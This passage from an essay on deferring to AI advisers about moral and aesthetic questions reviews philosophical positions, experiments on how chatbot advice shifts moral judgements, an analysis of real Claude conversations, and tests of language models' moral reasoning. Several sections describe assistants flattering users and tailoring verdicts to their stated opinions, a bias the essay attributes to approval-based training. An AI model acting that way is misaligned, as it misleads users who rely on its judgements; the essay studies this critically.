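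Lange has in mind medical scans and financial forecasts, where people can eventually find out whether a system was right. The best objection to extending his view to values is that nobody can produce a comparable track record for verdicts about right and wrong. Wallbank raised this problem about experts on art. If a system has no proven domain in ethics, the first of Lange's exceptions always applies, and on his account users should withhold deference. His account doesn't specify how much weight they should then give the output. Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions even on factual subjects.

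An assistant's agreement may also be weaker evidence than a person's. Bell mentions that LLMs tend to agree with and flatter users (sycophancy). If Joan's wording shows that she hopes to hear the move is acceptable, the reply may partly reflect her own opinion, and she would be counting that opinion twice.

### Reasoning with a personalised adviser

The answer to a question like Joan's depends heavily on who is asking. Benjamin Lang (a different philosopher from Benjamin Lange) uses decisions about a parent's end-of-life care as an example in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). He thinks general remarks about autonomy and beneficence leave something out, and he proposes AI advisers that learn each user's values from conversations, questionnaires and perhaps records of their behaviour.

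Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap. Suppose a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. If the adviser has modelled her as wanting to be a strict vegetarian, it might remind her of that. She might answer that she doesn't identify with vegetarianism. The adviser could have misunderstood her from the start, her values could have changed, or she could be making excuses because the food smells good. This makes it hard to know whether to keep to her earlier values or follow her present ones, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

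Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each have to justify their claims about the user's values. The adviser might ask what she used to believe, what she felt when she read its advice, and whether she has met demanding standards before. If a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the adviser should ask for more justification before updating its models. It shouldn't overrule her or assume that her considered values are always better than her impulses. Lang gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong.

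Lang also thinks that some choices are hard because the options are equally good in different ways, and the person has to decide which to value more. An adviser can help her see that she faces such a choice but can't make it for her. Lang's adviser tells the user only what she would probably tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, and never that something is right or wrong. Strictly speaking, she therefore doesn't defer to it about what is valuable. She may still defer to it about herself, and Lang recognises that she might accept a false claim about her values and then gradually change to fit it.

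The drawback of this modesty is that the advice is only as good as the user's ideals. Lang considers a committed eugenicist whose adviser might strengthen his resolve. Lang hopes that honest self-examination would tend to weaken bad values, but he offers no data for this empirical claim. He also accepts that the advice doesn't support a moral conclusion unless there is independent reason to trust the user's ideals.

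One of Matthieu Queloz's two criticisms of the project is that truths about value may not form a consistent system, in which case nobody could work out the answer to a new case from a person's earlier commitments. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) thinks this counts against personalised advisers and also limits general ones. Lang replies that this objection defeats only advisers that dictate an answer, since in co-reasoning the user still has to decide.

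The other objection is political, and more worrying. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz argues that the user and the adviser are badly unequal. If they disagree about what the user values, the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she may find that hard to resist. Whoever controls the adviser could use this power to manipulate her. Queloz also fears that personalised advice will turn injustices into problems of self-improvement. He wants to put protection from domination first, let the public contest the norms that advisers follow, and recognise civic burdens that personalisation cannot remove.

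Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that people should find overwhelming evidence hard to resist, just as a user should take it seriously if 30 close friends and relatives all remembered her feeling differently. He adds that outsiders would have little room to steer an adviser built to his design, because it would take in information only from its user. He accepts the priority of non-domination and supports public contestability, with reservations about how far democratic control should go. But he thinks an adviser that pushed civic burdens on an unwilling user would no longer be personalised.

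The comparison with friends is only partly convincing. Thirty people can check one another's memories, whereas the user would have to trust a single company's product to report its records fairly. Lang concedes that it is hard to verify whether a company has kept to his design. Even accurate records would show only what she used to value, and 132 reminders of her old opinion don't count against a good reason for changing it.

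### What Joan should do with the reply

| Position | What Joan does with the reply that the move isn't wrong | If she still thinks it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the better judge | She believes it, provided the assistant really is a better judge than she is. | She changes her mind. |
| Use the reasons only | She considers whether her father's safety and her own limits justify the move. | She keeps her view unless the reasons themselves change it. |
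| Weigh it with other evidence | She relies on the assistant for facts it has proved reliable about, and gives its verdict little weight. | She looks for something that she or the assistant has missed. |
| Reason with a personalised adviser | She would get a different reply, about what the person she wants to be would do. | She and the adviser try to work out whether her values have changed. |

In Savulescu and Maslen's version of deference, Joan would first have to rank her father's safety, his wishes, her promise and the needs of her own family. The program might also warn her not to decide tonight, because she has slept badly since his last fall. But the ranking is most of what she finds difficult, and if she knew how much her promise mattered compared with his safety, she would have little need to ask the program.

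Landes and colleagues would prefer the assistant to ask Joan what her mother feared when she asked for the promise. Joan might realise that her mother feared he would be abandoned, and that visiting him every other day in a good home nearby would not be abandoning him. She can keep this insight even if the assistant produced the question by imitating thousands of similar conversations. But if neither she nor the assistant thinks of paying for a carer to live in his house, she may never consider the option he would have chosen.

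According to Lange, it helps to split the question up. A well-tested medical system might be a good source on how likely Joan's father is to fall again, and she should normally accept its estimate. But no system has a track record of judging whether such a risk justifies moving someone against his wishes. Joan may also know that her father stopped eating during a week's stay in a care home last spring. The assistant couldn't have taken this into account, so she should tell it and ask again, or weigh the fact herself.

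Lang's adviser might remind Joan that she has often said she wants to be someone who keeps her word, and then ask whether she now sees the promise differently or is just exhausted. That could be very useful to her, but her father isn't part of the conversation, and what she owes him doesn't depend only on the kind of daughter she wants to be. Queloz's political worry also applies. Joan may have so few options because home care where she lives is scarce and expensive, which she can't fix by becoming a better daughter.

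The positions also differ in what Joan could tell her father if he asked why he had to leave his house. If she had deferred, she could only say that the assistant thought it was all right, which is no better than Peter telling an applicant that the others had called him sexist. Susienka writes about doctors, judges and citizens, but her point seems to hold at least as strongly within a family. Joan's father is owed an explanation from someone who understands what the house means to him. Joan could give him one after using an assistant in any of the other ways, and a better one if she had first asked him what he would most mind losing.

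## How people respond to AI advice on moral and personal questions

A user like Joan may intend to consider only an assistant's reasons but still be influenced by its verdict. Psychologists have begun to test this by giving people advice on moral problems and varying the advice's apparent source, the side it takes and the reasons it includes.

### Early experiments with ChatGPT

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. OpenAI's model GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, but not more compassionate. Writing better than philosophy beginners is a modest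 achievement, and people can admire a passage without changing their minds.

In a 2023 experiment with 767 participants, described by the Bavarian research institute bidt, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested whether advice from ChatGPT changes people's moral judgments. ChatGPT had argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Some participants read one of its answers, then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those advised not to.

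Yet 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* In an interview published by the University of Southern Denmark, the researchers say they also asked people what they would have answered without the advice. Even these answers differed depending on which advice people had read, so we can't find out how far people defer just by asking them.

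The same researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments caused this effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave some people the full answer and others only the sentence with the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage who judged it right to push the stranger.

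| Adviser and advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Giving an argument for the advice made no significant difference, regardless of who participants were told the adviser was. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out, and that a chatbot makes one easy to find. They republished the study in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

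The effect is very large, but the bridge case probably exaggerates it. Few people have a settled view on that dilemma, and none of the participants had to face the consequences of their answer. The researchers also kept only the 1,269 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, which would have removed many people who had barely read the advice.

### Selling a laptop to an uncle

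Ethan Landes, who co-wrote the paper on authority machines, has since tested advice on more ordinary problems. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas between a selfish option and an altruistic one. For example, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice.

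In Study 1, 189 people in the UK judged six of these dilemmas on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). Each participant read selfish or altruistic advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

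Going by the published statistics, the philosopher label could still have been about 10 points more or less persuasive than the ChatGPT label, and a study of this size might have missed the difference. Every participant also received advice, so we can't tell whether the selfish advice, the altruistic advice or both influenced people.

Study 2 dealt with the second problem by asking 490 people for their answer to a dilemma before and after they saw advice on it. After their first answer, they tried out AdviceAI, an assistant that was really GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated its advice far lower than the useful version's. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma, presented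 as coming from the same assistant.

Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, counting movement both towards and away from the advice. The assistant's earlier performance had no significant effect on how far people moved towards its advice. The published model implies that, on net, answers became about 18 points more selfish after selfish advice, whether the assistant had earlier been sensible or absurd. After altruistic advice, they became about 6 points more altruistic if the assistant had been sensible and 11 points if it had been absurd, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had picked two dilemmas on which advice had worked in Study 1, so these figures are weak evidence of the usual size of the effect.

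Study 3 tested the reasons themselves. Its 663 participants all used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

- **Good reasons.** The advice on the laptop mentioned what the extra $100 could pay for and said the uncle would probably understand.
- **No reasons.** The assistant recommended selling for more money and then neutrally restated the dilemma, so that the text was about as long.
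- **Bad reasons.** The assistant warned that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The type of justification accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how far people changed their answers (partial eta squared = 0.10). This effect came from the bad reasons. The groups given good reasons and no reasons didn't differ significantly, and their combined average went from 25.3 to 16.9. People given a recommendation without reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, while those given bad reasons moved about 7 points away from it.

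Landes and colleagues conclude by elimination that people defer "on a response-by-response basis". If people deferred because they trusted the adviser, the absurd assistant in Study 2 should have been less persuasive. If they were weighing the reasons, good reasons should have persuaded them more than none in Study 3. But the sentient laptops put people off, so they weren't following just anything. On this account, people check each answer for obvious signs of a problem and follow the recommendation if it "seems good enough". Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also concludes from four studies that people adopt AI advice on moral decisions to save effort.

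### Reasons people can supply for themselves

People who got advice without reasons may still have thought of reasons themselves. Anyone who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can see why somebody might do it, especially when the next sentences mention both prices. The recommendation could have prompted people to take the extra $100 more seriously. If so, it worked like Rahij's joke about Sonja's statistics, which sent her back to her draft without her having to trust him. The GPT-4o reasons might have added nothing because participants had already thought of them.

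This explanation works less well for the bad reasons, because people who read about sentient laptops could also have thought about the $100. Perhaps the nonsense distracted them, or made the selfish option look ridiculous. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted that bad reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

It is also possible that good reasons helped a little. The published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons, compared with 7 without. The spread of the answers suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from nothing to about 7 points, so reasons could even have doubled the effect of a bare recommendation. Krügel's experiment makes this less likely, since arguments added nothing in its larger sample, but its dilemma was far stranger.

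Some people may have changed their answers without deferring to the advice or reasoning about it. People often give the generous answer first because it looks better, and they may feel freer to admit what they would really do after receiving selfish advice. That would help explain why selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice in Study 2, although answers that started near the altruistic end also had less room to move in that direction. Study 3 had no group that answered twice without advice, so its results can't be used to tell how much people would have changed their answers anyway when asked again.

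Even if people were deferring, most of them may not have adopted the assistant's verdict. Landes and colleagues count it as deference when someone gives an adviser's word considerable weight as evidence, a looser standard than believing something because the adviser said it. The average of 16.9 is still on the altruistic side of the slider. It could reflect many people moving a little, or a few switching sides while the rest didn't move.

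Small adjustments may resemble the weighing that Lange recommends, but he also expects users to consider whether a system has been reliable, and the people in Study 2 apparently didn't. After the assistant had recommended potted plants, they gave its next recommendation as much weight as if its advice had been sensible all along. They had some reason to, because the new advice was visibly better, and they rated the assistant more highly after reading it. They still rated it well below the assistant that had been useful from the start.

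### Choosing an adviser and giving away money

Reasons seem to matter more when people choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

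If a parent who cares most about family were offered a promotion that would mean less time with the children, the second kind of adviser would recommend taking it, because the extra money is a way of caring for the children. Participants said they preferred this kind of adviser 40% of the time, significantly more often than either of the others. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched them on both. They also became warier, rejecting all three advisers 12% of the time when they only wanted a consultation, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

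Perhaps people like an adviser who starts from what they care about and shows them something they had missed. But Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that supposedly opposed their values. The study also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they changed their minds. People might choose an adviser for its reasons and then follow its recommendations without thinking much about those reasons.

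Advice may also have less effect when something is at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some participants discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants found the chatbot considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was significant.

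This doesn't contradict the laptop studies, because nobody told the advisers which side to take. When advisers suggested an amount, it averaged about £36 for both people and the chatbot, and the chatbot mostly went along with what the participant already wanted to do. Maier and colleagues therefore tested whether consulting an adviser changes what people give, not whether people follow a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. Their statistical evidence that the chatbot made no difference compared with no advice is weak. The trust ratings differ from those in Study 1 because the human adviser there was supposedly a philosopher with a PhD, while here it was another participant, who wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation to the chatbot's 525.

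### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't measure how often people hand over moral judgements when no researcher has asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

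One of their categories is "value judgment distortion potential", which covers users delegating moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the assistant. The word "potential" is there because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values really are. The category has four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. |
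| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps her own authority. |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong. |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who called every conversation mild would pass it on all but the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

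Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be at least 10,000 severe cases a day. Cases were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of three problems. The other two problems were distorted beliefs about reality and handing over value-laden decisions. The rate was below 1% for conversations about software development.

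These rates don't measure how often people defer about values. If Joan asked once whether it would be wrong to move her father, and believed the answer, her conversation would probably count as mild at most. Eleanor's friend settled a single question for her, and that wouldn't count as moderate either. The moderate and severe levels cover people who rely on an assistant repeatedly, which is closer to what Ransom and Lord worry about in art.

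In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for a moral judgement themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely challenged the answer. The assistant most often judged somebody's character. In conversations about romantic relationships, for instance, it called partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "abusive". People readily accept thick words like these from others, usually because the speaker knows what happened. Someone who calls a remark "cruel", for example, has usually heard it or heard about it from someone who did. The assistant has only the user's account, probably of one side of a quarrel, and adds only the evaluation, so the user lacks the usual reason to trust such a word.

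Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in the 1.5 million conversations of a user adopting a judgement at odds with her own values. They could detect this only if the user showed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. The data would not show that someone ended a relationship on the assistant's advice and regretted it a year later, or that someone asked the assistant for a verdict, argued about it with her sister and then ignored it.

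Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users, and we don't know how they would have rated a reply that asked what they themselves thought. Still, nothing in the ratings suggests that users generally share philosophers' discomfort about moral deference.

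### An experiment on merit and verdict

None of these studies tests claims about merit separately from verdicts about what is right or what should be done. Landes and colleagues asked what should be done, and Krügel and colleagues asked whether pushing the stranger was right. Sharma and colleagues looked for claims about what people deserve, such as "you deserve better", but put them in the same category as judgements of right and wrong.

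A better test would start with people who have listened to a piece of music and not found it beautiful, because Nguyen and Budd disagree most clearly about such people. An assistant would tell one group that the piece is beautiful, tell a second that it deserves to be found beautiful, and give a third a neutral description of the same length. Half of each group would also get reasons. Before and after the message, everyone would rate whether the piece is beautiful, whether it deserves to be found beautiful, whether they find it beautiful, and whether most listeners would enjoy it. They could also play the piece again, and the researchers would record how long they listened.

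The accounts make different predictions about listeners who still don't find the piece beautiful after hearing that it deserves to be found so:

| Account | "It deserves to be found beautiful" | "It is beautiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Agreement rises. | Agreement doesn't rise. |
| Budd | Agreement rises. | Agreement rises as well. |
| Predictive | Agreement rises only if people expect others to enjoy the piece more. | The same. |

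If Nguyen is right, these listeners should also spend longer replaying the piece than the group given the neutral description. Researchers would first have to check whether people hear "it deserves to be found beautiful" as just an emphatic way of calling it beautiful. If they do, the two ratings would rise together whichever account was right.

The moral half of the experiment could describe a manager who presents a junior colleague's work as her own and has no excuse. The assistant would say either that what she did was wrong or that she deserves blame, and participants would rate how much they agree with each claim and how angry they are at her. If people treat being wrong as the same thing as deserving blame, hearing that she deserves blame should make them more willing to call the act wrong, even if they feel no angrier. If a full moral judgement includes a feeling, as Fletcher thinks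 it may, they should accept that she deserves blame but hesitate to call the act wrong until they feel something.

To separate deference from people's own reasoning, researchers should toss a coin to decide whether the assistant's message is favourable or unfavourable. After the second set of ratings, they would tell half the participants about the coin toss and ask everyone to answer again. Participants who had relied on the assistant's judgement should move back towards their first answer once they learn of the toss, because they would have lost their reason for changing it. If the message had instead led them to notice something in the music, or in what the manager did, they should keep their new answer. Some people would probably keep a borrowed opinion out of habit, so the researchers should also ask participants to explain their final answers.

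The experiment would have to be much larger than earlier ones. If answers varied as much as they did in Study 3, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would take more than 800 people in each. Having every participant judge several pieces of music and several moral cases would reduce that number.

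## What the merit distinction implies for relying on AI

Suppose Tim asks an AI assistant about the jazz album, and it replies, "This album deserves your admiration, even if you can't hear why yet." If Jane had told him this, Nguyen would let him believe it and keep listening, although he couldn't yet call the album beautiful. Nguyen's proposal is about human advisers and doesn't mention AI, so it leaves open whether Tim may also believe the assistant. He trusts Jane's taste in jazz but has no such reason to trust the assistant, so he needs to know where its reply comes from.

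### Reports, judgements and predictions

The assistant's training text probably includes decades of jazz criticism, so "it deserves your admiration" may be a summary of what good judges wrote about the album. Tim can accept the merit claim on this basis, much as people who haven't read Homer rely on critics when they believe he was a great poet. But the summary leaves out who the critics were and whether they disagreed. Tim should ask for names and look up a review or two, especially since assistants sometimes invent sources.

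If nobody has reviewed the album, the assistant has no reviews to report. Its reply could then support a merit claim only if the assistant can judge the music for itself. It would have to get from the features of the recording to the response they call for, as Jane does when she listens.

The assistant may instead be predicting approval, for example by guessing that most people enjoy this album or that Tim will like being told to give it another try. Such guesses can be accurate and useful, but they don't show that the album deserves admiration. Similarly, a system could correctly predict that everyone in a village will be terrified of caterpillars, even though the caterpillars don't merit fear.

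Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction for moral questions. One task is to predict what people would say, which means estimating

P(j | q, π)

or how likely a population π is to give the judgement j on question q. The other is to apply the principles of a moral theory to the morally relevant features of a case, and to reach a judgement with a valid justification. A system can do well at either task and badly at the other. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare the prediction task to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A system that did this perfectly would repeat common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

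The formula also shows that a report of merit can differ from a prediction of approval only in whom π includes. Tim learns something about the album's merit from the estimate if π is the small group of people who know jazz best, but he learns only what is popular if π is everybody who uses the assistant. An assistant is trained on text from experts and everybody else, and Tim can't see whose opinions shaped the reply.

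### Training on approval

Companies commonly have people rate an assistant's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This would make the assistant's claims about merit more accurate if the raters could tell which albums deserve admiration. But a rater who has never heard the album can judge only whether a reply sounds informed and helpful, and one who has heard it and disliked it may mark down a reply that says he is missing something. In both cases, the training rewards a reply for pleasing the rater, even if it is wrong about the album's merit.

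Sycophancy is a predictable result, and it does particular damage to claims about merit. Jane's remark was useful to Tim because she disagreed with him, but a sycophantic assistant would tell Tim that the album is overrated and Jane that it is a masterpiece. Tim can test for this by starting two new conversations and saying in one that he loves the album and in the other that he can't stand it. If the assessment changes with his opinion, he learns nothing about the music from it. If it stays the same, he has ruled out sycophancy, but the assessment could still be wrong.

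Training a model on approval doesn't make every reply a prediction of approval, because the model has also learned from what critics wrote, and a company can hire experts to do the rating. But to users, a well-founded claim about merit can look exactly like a flattering one.

### Judging merit without feeling

It is unclear whether AI systems feel anything. If they don't, it may seem that they can't know what deserves admiration or blame.

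Nguyen's own account suggests that an AI could know that something merits being found beautiful without finding it beautiful itself. His museum director knows this about the Turner, although the painting doesn't move her. If she can learn it from experts, perhaps a machine can too.

But the director has found other paintings beautiful, so she understands the kind of response the experts think the Turner deserves. A system that has never found anything beautiful would be as unable to see beauty in any work as she is in the Turner. It could still pass on what critics say, just as someone can deliver a message in a language he doesn't speak, and Tim could learn from it. So a lack of feeling doesn't stop an assistant from reporting merit, but it is a more serious obstacle to judging an album that nobody has reviewed.

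A defender of the machine could point out that a person blind from birth can learn a tomato's colour from an instrument. Nobody has an instrument for beauty, or a rule that leads from an album's features to its merit, but a system might pick up patterns too complicated for anyone to state. We could test this by having it assess unreviewed albums and seeing whether good judges later agreed. If they usually did, Tim would have reason to take its assessments seriously, even if it felt nothing. Its authority would still depend on listeners who do respond to music, because only their agreement would show that it had found the right patterns.

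How much feeling matters probably also depends on the response. A grizzly merits fear because it is dangerous, and a system can learn how dangerous grizzlies are from records of attacks. No comparable set of facts establishes that a joke is funny. Blame seems closer to fear, since whether someone deserves it depends largely on what harm she did, what she intended and whether she had an excuse. One could establish all of this without getting angry. It is less clear whether a system without feelings could tell how badly a public humiliation hurts, though many people have written about suffering one. Such a system seems better placed to judge what deserves blame than what deserves to be found beautiful.

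### Tests of moral judgement

Even if a system can judge moral matters in principle, it may do so badly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction in the dilemmas more than people did, even when acting would help more people. Unlike the people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

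Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 new participants, and again when they used everyday conflicts from an internet forum. They then compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had strong biases, but the version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the chatbot training caused the biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies isn't enough to detect such faults.

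Smaller changes can also affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Answers can vary even when the question stays the same. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o was asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer otherwise. So the preference for "no" is only a tendency, and a user who asks once may get a different answer from the next user. OpenAI's o1-mini said "yes" 99.2% of the time, but that consistency doesn't show that "yes" is correct.

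These experiments test whether judgements stay the same when they should, whereas Kilov and colleagues tested whether models notice what matters. They gave six models and some lay people 12 short moral scenarios from published research, and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without being asked for their own verdicts. The models' answers did at least as well as the lay people's on every task.

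The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying those features. The published estimates imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to a lay person's about 54% of the time on the old scenarios, but only 41% on the new ones. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

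The test was slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on high scores in older tests. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar examined 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found only one that required a model to pick out the relevant details from raw information. Only three tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

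Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding them to a scenario can shift models' moral judgements by over 30%, even when the right answer is fairly clear. It also found that negative details made models more likely to say that everyone involved was at fault. People who describe their own quarrels to an assistant are likely to include many such details.

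### Cognitive islands

The assessors in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to lay people's. Moral philosophers may be no better than anyone else at these cases, or the assessors, who were ordinary members of the public, may have been unable to recognise a better answer. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* gives a general account of this difficulty, calling a field a cognitive island if a person needs expertise in it to tell who else is an expert.

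An island is a field with no test that outsiders can understand and no link to a field that has one. Most fields aren't islands. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few of us can check the work of particle physicists, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and we can all see that their reactors run. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are among the most likely islands. If he is right, an AI assistant's success at programming or mathematics is little evidence that its moral advice is good, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on what is right or wrong.

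Michael Cholbi concludes from a similar argument that nobody can use moral experts, because people who need one can't recognise one and people who can recognise one don't need one. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. In one of his examples, a friend keeps pointing out details in artworks that he had missed but can then see for himself. He confirms each detail with his own eye, yet ends up with good reason to think hers is sharper. Tim could test an assistant in the same way. If it often directs him to things in the music that he then hears, he has some reason to follow its next suggestion.

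Another of Nguyen's examples is less encouraging for AI. Someone who knows he is bad at noticing racial insensitivity trusts his friend Jed about a Halloween costume, because Jed judges well on other moral matters. This works if people who are perceptive about some parts of morality tend to be perceptive about others. That assumption is riskier for language models, because some did well on familiar scenarios and badly on new ones. Sycophancy adds to the risk, since an assistant that adapts to each user's opinions will seem perceptive to all of them.

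Nguyen's greatest worry is what he calls a runaway echo chamber. People with poor judgement tend to choose advisers who share their faults, and the advisers then strengthen those faults. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a moral adviser who makes him worse. This can happen to someone doing his honest best. A sycophantic AI assistant makes it easier, because he doesn't have to look for an adviser who agrees with him.

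An official certificate for moral advisers wouldn't solve the problem. Drawing on Sarah McGrath, Nguyen argues that people with different moral outlooks would disagree about who deserved one. Tests of AI systems face the same objection. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 evaluations compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or paid volunteers. A high score on such a test may show only that the model agrees with whoever set the standard.

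### Choosing works for a school

Suppose a music teacher asks an assistant which works her school should teach. Nguyen's distinction fits her case well, since her position is like that of his museum director. Nguyen says he would defer to musicians and musical scholars about what music the students at his university should hear. The teacher can likewise accept that a work deserves study if the assistant is reporting what such people think. She should ask who recommends each work and who disagrees. A summary of critics' opinions is likely to leave out works that critics dismissed out of prejudice.

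She still has to listen to a piece before telling her class that it is beautiful, and her pupils will learn more from her if she can hear what is good in it. She also can't tell from the scholars' opinions which of 50 worthy works would suit these pupils.

An optimist would let her believe that the works are beautiful, as long as the scholars are good judges and she doesn't pretend to have heard them all. Hopkins would normally want her to listen first. But if she has to submit a long list by Friday, his norm probably wouldn't apply to most of it, just as it doesn't apply to someone choosing a film.

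### Choosing a picture for home

Merit matters much less to someone who asks which of three prints to hang above her own sofa. She wants to know which one she will find beautiful, and experts can't settle that for her. The most useful thing the assistant can offer here is a prediction of her reaction, even though that prediction is not evidence of merit. If the assistant has a record of which pictures she has kept and taken down, it may predict quite well. She can use the prediction to decide which print to look at first, and then see whether she likes it.

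Sycophancy can still mislead her. If she says she is leaning towards the Turner, the assistant may simply give her reasons to choose it. She might enjoy reading them but tire of the picture within a month.

Optimists would let her believe on good authority that the Turner is beautiful, and pessimists wouldn't, but both can advise her not to hang it if it doesn't move her. By Nguyen's argument from engagement, she would also miss the pleasure of looking and comparing if she let the assistant choose.

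### Reporting a colleague

Amir works in a charity's finance office. He has noticed that a colleague, Lena, twice claimed expenses for train journeys on days when he thinks she worked at home. He asks an AI assistant whether he should report her, and it replies that her conduct deserves blame.

If wrongness is merited blame, Amir can't accept this merit claim without also accepting the verdict, whereas Tim can accept the one about the album and still withhold his verdict. The merit distinction therefore doesn't protect Amir from a bad verdict, and he has to consider whether the reply is reliable enough to believe.

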